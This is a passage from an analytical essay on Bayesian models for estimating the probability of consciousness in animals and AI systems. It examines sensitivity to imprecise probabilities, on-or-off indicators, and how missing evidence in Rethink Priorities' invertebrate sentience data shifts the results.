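The independence assumption is hardest to defend for theories that require several features at once. If a theory requires two features for consciousness, a system with only one of them can't be conscious if the theory is true. But if both features are rated as strong support and strongly demanding, the model would multiply the odds by 6.7 for the feature the system has and by 0.3 for the one it lacks, raising the probability from 0.167 to about 0.28. Shiller and colleagues assumed independence because correlated features would need many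 more numbers and much more computing. They say future versions could add correlations.

### How much errors in the numbers matter

Nobody can measure most of the numbers in the model, so it matters whether rough estimates are good enough. The model is a belief network, a set of variables linked by probabilities, and researchers have tested such networks on problems with known answers.

Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996), in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, studied networks that diagnose liver and bile diseases. They converted verbal ratings of how often a disease causes a symptom into probabilities for these networks. Even extreme changes to the conversion, and large amounts of random noise, reduced accuracy only modestly. Grading each disease and symptom on two levels instead of four (absent, mild, moderate and severe) had no significant effect, which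 gives some support to the present-or-absent variables in the Digital Consciousness Model.

Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) explain these findings in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* With all the test results available, the networks gave the correct diagnoses an average probability of 0.978, and noise hardly changes a probability so close to 1. The researchers conclude that identifying the right symptoms, diseases and connections matters more than giving each connection an exact number.

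Their score is also unaffected by errors that cancel out, because it is the average probability given to the truth. In their example, 70% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease. One system always gives the disease a probability of 0.7, while another gives it 1 half the time and 0.4 the other half. Both score 0.58, but the first has a Brier score of 0.21 and the second 0.30, where lower is better. Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, criticise the average as a measure on similar grounds. They tested three networks for diagnosing faults in aircraft and found some more sensitive than earlier work had suggested.

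Henrion and colleagues' results offer limited reassurance for sentience research. They generated their test patients from the networks, so the connections were correct by construction, whereas theories of consciousness disagree about which connections are correct. They also added random noise rather than the shared bias that a panel of like-minded experts might have. Errors do least harm when verdicts are close to 0 or 1, and most verdicts on chickens and chatbots are not.

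Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, show that small changes to the input probabilities of a Bayesian network can have large effects on its output. In their example, there is a report that people are leaving a building, but nobody has seen smoke, and the network gives a 50% probability that somebody tampered with the alarm. Raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 increases that to 65%, because it nearly doubles the prior odds. They prove that the change in an input's odds limits how far the answer can move, so an error near 0 or 1 can change the answer more than an error of the same size near the middle.

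In the Digital Consciousness Model, the result is more sensitive to the evidential weights than to the experts' credences. In the one-indicator model, raising the credence from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the result from 0.246 to 0.286. Keeping the credence at 0.5 but reducing the share of non-conscious systems with the indicator from 20% to 2% moves it to 0.46. The choice between rating an indicator "moderately" or "overwhelmingly" demanding therefore matters much more than one expert's choice between 0.5 and 0.6.

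Errors in the credences still add up when they all go in the same direction. Suppose ten independent indicators, with the weights of the one-indicator model, are all rated "lean yes". The probability of consciousness is 0.37 if the true credences are all 0.5, 0.66 if they are all at the midpoint of 0.625, and 0.89 if they are all 0.75. Using a verbal label instead of a number makes little difference for one indicator in this kind of model, but for ten indicators with the same label, it leaves unclear whether the system is probably conscious.

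### Indicators that are simply on or off

*From cacophony to hierarchy*, which sorts theories of consciousness by level of description, also uses a belief network. Chandaria and colleagues count each of its 37 indicators as either active or not, rather than giving it a credence. Nine indicators concern behaviour, seven concern computation, seven concern the physical pattern of cause and effect inside the system, six concern how a living body maintains itself, and eight concern how it interacts with its environment.

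Each of these five levels has a yes-or-no variable for whether the system meets the requirements of theories at that level. The variables form a chain. By default, a system has an 80% chance of meeting the requirements at the next, less detailed level if it meets those at the current one, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Evidence about a living body therefore also bears on computation and behaviour, and evidence from behaviour bears weakly on the body. The final figure averages the five levels' probabilities, weighted by how likely each level is to be the one that matters for consciousness.

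Chandaria and colleagues took the verbal ratings of support and demandingness from the closest indicators in the Digital Consciousness Model, but converted them into numbers that make each indicator count for more. They also attached indicators directly to the levels, without subfeatures to limit how much similar indicators add up. These choices help explain why a human with every indicator gets 1.000, compared with 0.85 in the Digital Consciousness Model. They warn that ratios based on humans may not apply to machines, although their example uses the same set of ratios for every system.

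Since an indicator can't be half active, doubt about the indicators has to appear as separate scenarios. For current chatbots, Chandaria and colleagues describe two:

- An optimist accepts most of the behavioural and computational indicators, for instance by reading research on the models' internal workings as evidence that they monitor their own states. At the three deeper levels almost nothing is active. With equal weights on the levels, the result is 0.397.
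- A sceptic accepts only the conversational tests that chatbots pass by imitating people. The result is 0.005.

Changing the weights on the levels moves the optimist's result further. It rises to 0.793 with 40% on each of the behavioural and computational levels, and falls to 0.099 with 40% on each of the two levels that concern the body and its environment. The sceptic's result stays below 0.01 throughout. These results produce the range from below 0.01 to about 0.8. Chandaria and colleagues stress that the range illustrates sensitivity to assumptions and is not an estimate of the probability.

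The optimist's results are close to the combined weight of the behavioural and computational levels. With equal weights, those two levels have 40% of the total and the result is 0.397. With weights that favour them, they have 80% and the result is 0.793. On the optimist's reading, the network gives a probability near 1 that the chatbot meets the requirements at those two levels and near 0 that it meets them at the others, so its output is little more than the reader's prior confidence in two groups of theories.

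Chandaria and colleagues invented activations for a fly as an illustration, and with equal weights it gets 0.913. They attribute the contrast with the optimist's chatbot to the chain, since a detailed level supports a coarser one more strongly than the reverse. That is part of the reason, but the fly's activations aren't simply the chatbot's in reverse. The fly has four of the nine behavioural indicators and four of seven at each of the next two levels, while the chatbot has almost nothing at three of the five levels.

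Averaging would work for this network as well as it does for the Digital Consciousness Model. A reader who thought the optimist and the sceptic equally likely to be right could take the midpoint of 0.397 and 0.005, about 0.20. That single number would be more useful for a calculation, but it would hide the fact that neither reading of the evidence supports a value close to it. The paper's interactive tool shows an interval around each result, but the interval reflects only uncertainty about the prior at the most detailed level. It doesn't include uncertainty about whether an indicator is active, which is where the optimist and the sceptic differ.

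## What to do when the evidence is missing

In its 2019 table of 53 indicators of sentience across 12 invertebrate taxa, Rethink Priorities found no evidence for 43.6% of the combinations. Any method that turns the table into a verdict needs a rule for the empty cells, and that rule can affect the verdict more than the ratings in the filled cells.

### Four reasons for a gap

Evidence is often missing because nobody has looked for it. Researchers have not investigated self-recognition, deception or uncertainty monitoring in at least 83% of the invertebrate taxa. Rethink Priorities explains that in many cases nobody has been interested in the trait, and in many others nobody knows how to test for it.

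In other cases nobody has run a direct test, but biologists studying the animal for other reasons would probably have noticed the indicator if the animal had it. Rethink Priorities reports that tool use falls into this group for more than 58% of the taxa, and that indirect evidence suggests invertebrates in general do not play.

Rethink Priorities says doubt comes more often from direct tests whose results conflict or are hard to interpret than from a lack of data. Its example is the bluestreak cleaner wrasse, a fish that reportedly passed the mirror test for self-recognition. The sample was small, the finding was controversial, and the team did not feel qualified to judge it.

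Finally, an indicator may not apply. Humans usually grimace in pain, but an insect's hard exoskeleton makes grimacing impossible.

The verbal scale and a single probability handle these cases differently:

| Situation | Entry in the 2019 table | Single probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has looked | "Unknown" | A guess, often 0.5 |
| Indirect studies should have shown it and didn't | "Not observed" | A low number |
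| Studies conflict | Usually "lean no" or "lean yes", with a comment | A number near 0.5 |
| The indicator cannot apply | No entry of its own | 0, although the absence means nothing |

Verbal labels distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence, which a credence of 0.5 alone does not. Neither scale works well for grimacing in insects, because both record how confident a rater is that the indicator is present, but not how much its absence bears on sentience. A rater can be certain that insects don't grimace, but a sentient insect couldn't grimace either, so the absence of grimacing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the probability of sentience.

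When an indicator doesn't apply to a kind of animal or system, the remedy is to drop it for that kind. The Digital Consciousness Model includes an indicator called Cross-Modal Learning Deficits, which Shiller and colleagues define as difficulty in transferring a skill from one sense or type of input to another. An expert could truthfully answer "no" both for a system that transfers skills perfectly and for a program that accepts only text and so has nothing to transfer between. Rethink Priorities says that very few of its own indicators may be relevant to AI systems, which have no evolutionary history.

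### Zero, omission and one half

The simulation in Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* counts every "unknown" indicator as absent by default. Shiller and colleagues leave an indicator out if they have no data on it, for instance because the experts withheld judgement. A rater who has to enter a number may write 0.5.

The table shows how much the results of these choices differ in the one-indicator model, in which 80% of sentient kinds and 20% of other kinds have the indicator. It also gives the results for three independent, unstudied indicators with the same weights.

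| Treatment | One unstudied indicator | Three |
|---|---|---|
| Count as absent | 0.048 | 0.003 |
| Leave out | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Credence of 0.5 | 0.246 | 0.30 |
| Credence of 0.3 | 0.167 | 0.13 |

A rater who knows nothing about three indicators can end up with a probability of sentience of 0.003 or 0.30, depending only on how the model handles missing evidence.

If one indicator is missing, giving it a credence of 0.3, the model's own starting probability for the indicator, leaves the probability of sentience unchanged. Doing this for three indicators lowers that probability to 0.13, and for ten to about 0.06, because separate draws at 0.3 produce too few lists with many indicators present. No single default number has the same effect as leaving the missing indicators out.

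Leaving out indicators that lack evidence works only if raters leave them blank. If fifteen experts skip a question and one guesses 0.5, the average of the answers is 0.5, and the model would presumably treat it like any other 0.5. Paying experts to finish the whole survey may also have encouraged guesses.

Duffy's simulation counts unknown indicators as absent, so they add nothing to an animal's total, while an indicator rated "likely no" adds 0.125 on average. If a laboratory tested spiders for a previously unknown indicator and found good evidence that they lack it, the spider's total would go up.

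Duffy's estimates for two flies suggest how much missing data may matter. Duffy gave black soldier flies the same prior as fruit flies, but after the simulation the average probability of sentience was 0.451 for fruit flies and 0.294 for black soldier flies. By the rule that seems to produce these figures, the fruit fly's total was roughly six times as large. Some of that difference may be real, but fruit flies are among the most closely studied animals, and the two flies seem unlikely to differ so much.

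Duffy warns that treating missing data as evidence against sentience is biased against little-studied animals, and that readers should be cautious about the fall in the probabilities for many invertebrates. When critics suggested that Rethink Priorities' estimates for animals were too high, it cited the same choice in its defence, replying that treating missing data this way works against animals.

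That answers the suspicion of favouritism, but it doesn't make the zeros accurate. Low estimates guard against wasting money on animals that feel nothing, but they raise the risk of neglecting animals that suffer. They also distort comparisons between species, because they penalise most the animals that scientists have ignored.

### When a failed search is evidence

Absence of evidence is evidence of absence to the extent that a search would have succeeded if there had been something to find. Call the probability that a study would detect the indicator, if the animal has it, *d*. Assume that studies never report an indicator that isn't there. With the weights of the one-indicator model, the likelihood ratio for "studied and not found" is:

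(1 − 0.8*d*) / (1 − 0.2*d*)

When a study finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is the probability of that result if the animal is sentient, divided by the probability of that result if it isn't.

Suppose that biologists have filmed a species of cockroach for years to study how it moves, and nobody has seen it use a tool. If there is an even chance that the films would have caught any tool use, *d* is 0.5 and the ratio is 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. The probability of sentience falls from 0.167 to 0.118. Other values of *d* give these results:

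| Chance of detection | Likelihood ratio | Probability of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody looked) | 1 | 0.167 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.158 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.118 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.064 |
| 1 (a perfect test) | 0.25 | 0.048 |

Leaving an indicator out is the right treatment when nobody has looked for it. Duffy's default instead sets it to zero, which would be right if a perfect test had found the indicator absent.

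"Not observed" belongs somewhere in between, and the label doesn't show where. If the filmed cockroaches lived in bare dishes with nothing to pick up, the chance of detection, *d*, might be close to zero however many hours of film there are. More studies help only if they could fail for different reasons. Three independent studies, each with a 0.5 chance of detection, have a combined chance of 0.875, but three sets of films of bare dishes would have little more chance than one.

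A direct test can also have a low chance of detection. Rethink Priorities notes that the mirror test is poorly suited to dogs, which rely mainly on smell and hearing, and to gorillas, which treat eye contact as a threat. Cows also fail the test. If cows are sentient, as most people believe, then many sentient animals fail, and an invertebrate's failure is weak evidence against its sentience.

Shiller and colleagues say that the absence of some features in their Digital Consciousness Model isn't particularly meaningful, and they typically rate these features as undemanding. But when the model converts ratings into numbers, an undemanding rating makes a feature's absence stronger evidence against consciousness. For example, on the computational analogy stance, which looks for a functional resemblance to human information processing, biological similarity has moderate support and is strongly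 undemanding. Finding it multiplies the odds of consciousness by about 1.08, and its absence multiplies them by about 0.36. A feature whose absence means little would need a demanding rating instead. Weak support combined with "overwhelmingly demanding", for instance, gives multipliers of about 9.8 for presence and 0.8 for absence.

### Studies go where scientists expect success

Leaving out unstudied indicators can be unfair because scientists don't choose what to study at random. Rethink Priorities notes that positive results are easier to publish, so academics have an incentive to look for traits they already expect to find. It also cites research showing that scientists prefer animals that are large, endangered, charismatic or similar to humans, and that papers on popular species are more likely to be published.

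A hypothetical animal shows how selective testing can skew a verdict. It has five of ten independent indicators, each with the weights of the one-indicator model. If we knew all ten answers, the five present and five absent would cancel out, and the probability of sentience would stay at 0.167. But researchers have tested only the four indicators they thought it most likely to have, and found all four. The animal has one of the six they didn't test.

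| Treatment of the six untested indicators | Probability of sentience |
|---|---|
| Count as absent | 0.012 |
| Leave out | 0.98 |
| Credence of 0.5 each | 0.84 |
| Credence of one in six each, the true share | 0.29 |

Leaving the gaps out gives the worst overestimate here, because the model's data then include four successes and no failures. Counting them as absent gives an underestimate. A credence that allows for how the researchers chose their tests gives the best result, but a real rater wouldn't know the true share of untested indicators that are present.

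Some cells marked "unknown" may also reflect an unpublished experiment that found nothing. Suppose there is a 40% chance that somebody has tested an animal for a given indicator, and that journals publish every positive result but only a quarter of negative ones. The chance of a gap in the literature is then 60% if the animal has the indicator and 90% if it doesn't. With the weights of the one-indicator model, the gap has a likelihood ratio of about 0.79 and lowers the probability of sentience from 0.167 to 0.136.

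If the chance that somebody has run the test is 90%, as it might be for a fruit fly, the same gap lowers the probability to about 0.07. An "unknown" is therefore stronger evidence of absence in a heavily studied animal than in a neglected one. Duffy's simulation assigns zero in both cases, and the Welfare Range Table assigns 50% in both.

### Other defaults

Critics have objected to the treatment of missing data from both sides. *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* argues that the project's additive scoring is flawed, firstly because the academic literature lacks information. Others say the estimates must be too high because the literature contains so few negative results.

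Rethink Priorities calls the second objection a good one. It accepts that discounting its welfare ranges by 25–50% might make sense, but not by 90%. It reasons that researchers have often discovered surprising abilities in animals, so at least some of the unknowns should turn out to be positive. This is sensible, but one discount for every species can't correct a bias that varies between species. The organisation also finds it implausible that bees have a larger welfare range than salmon, as its estimates imply, and suspects that fish score low largely because researchers have neglected them. It left the result unchanged because any adjustment would have been arbitrary.

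It suggests two less arbitrary ways to fill the gaps in future work. Reviewers could infer an animal's traits from more distant relatives than they had time to consider, or use a statistical method that estimates the empty cells from patterns in the filled ones. Either would probably bring black soldier flies closer to fruit flies. Even a rough base rate would be better than 0.5. Rethink Priorities found operant conditioning, in which an animal learns from the consequences of its actions, in three-quarters of the invertebrate taxa. For an untested invertebrate, a credence somewhat below 0.75 would be a reasonable start, because scientists tend to test the animals most likely to show the trait.

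Both suggestions have limits. Rethink Priorities itself warns that an animal's traits are difficult to predict from a relative's. Standard methods for missing data assume that the chance of a gap doesn't depend on the missing answer, once we allow for what the filled cells show. Selective study and unpublished failures break that assumption, so these methods would need an estimate of how scientists choose their experiments, which the table doesn't record.

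A statistical method for filling gaps would help least in the rows with the most gaps. For self-recognition or deception, it would have data from at most two invertebrate taxa.
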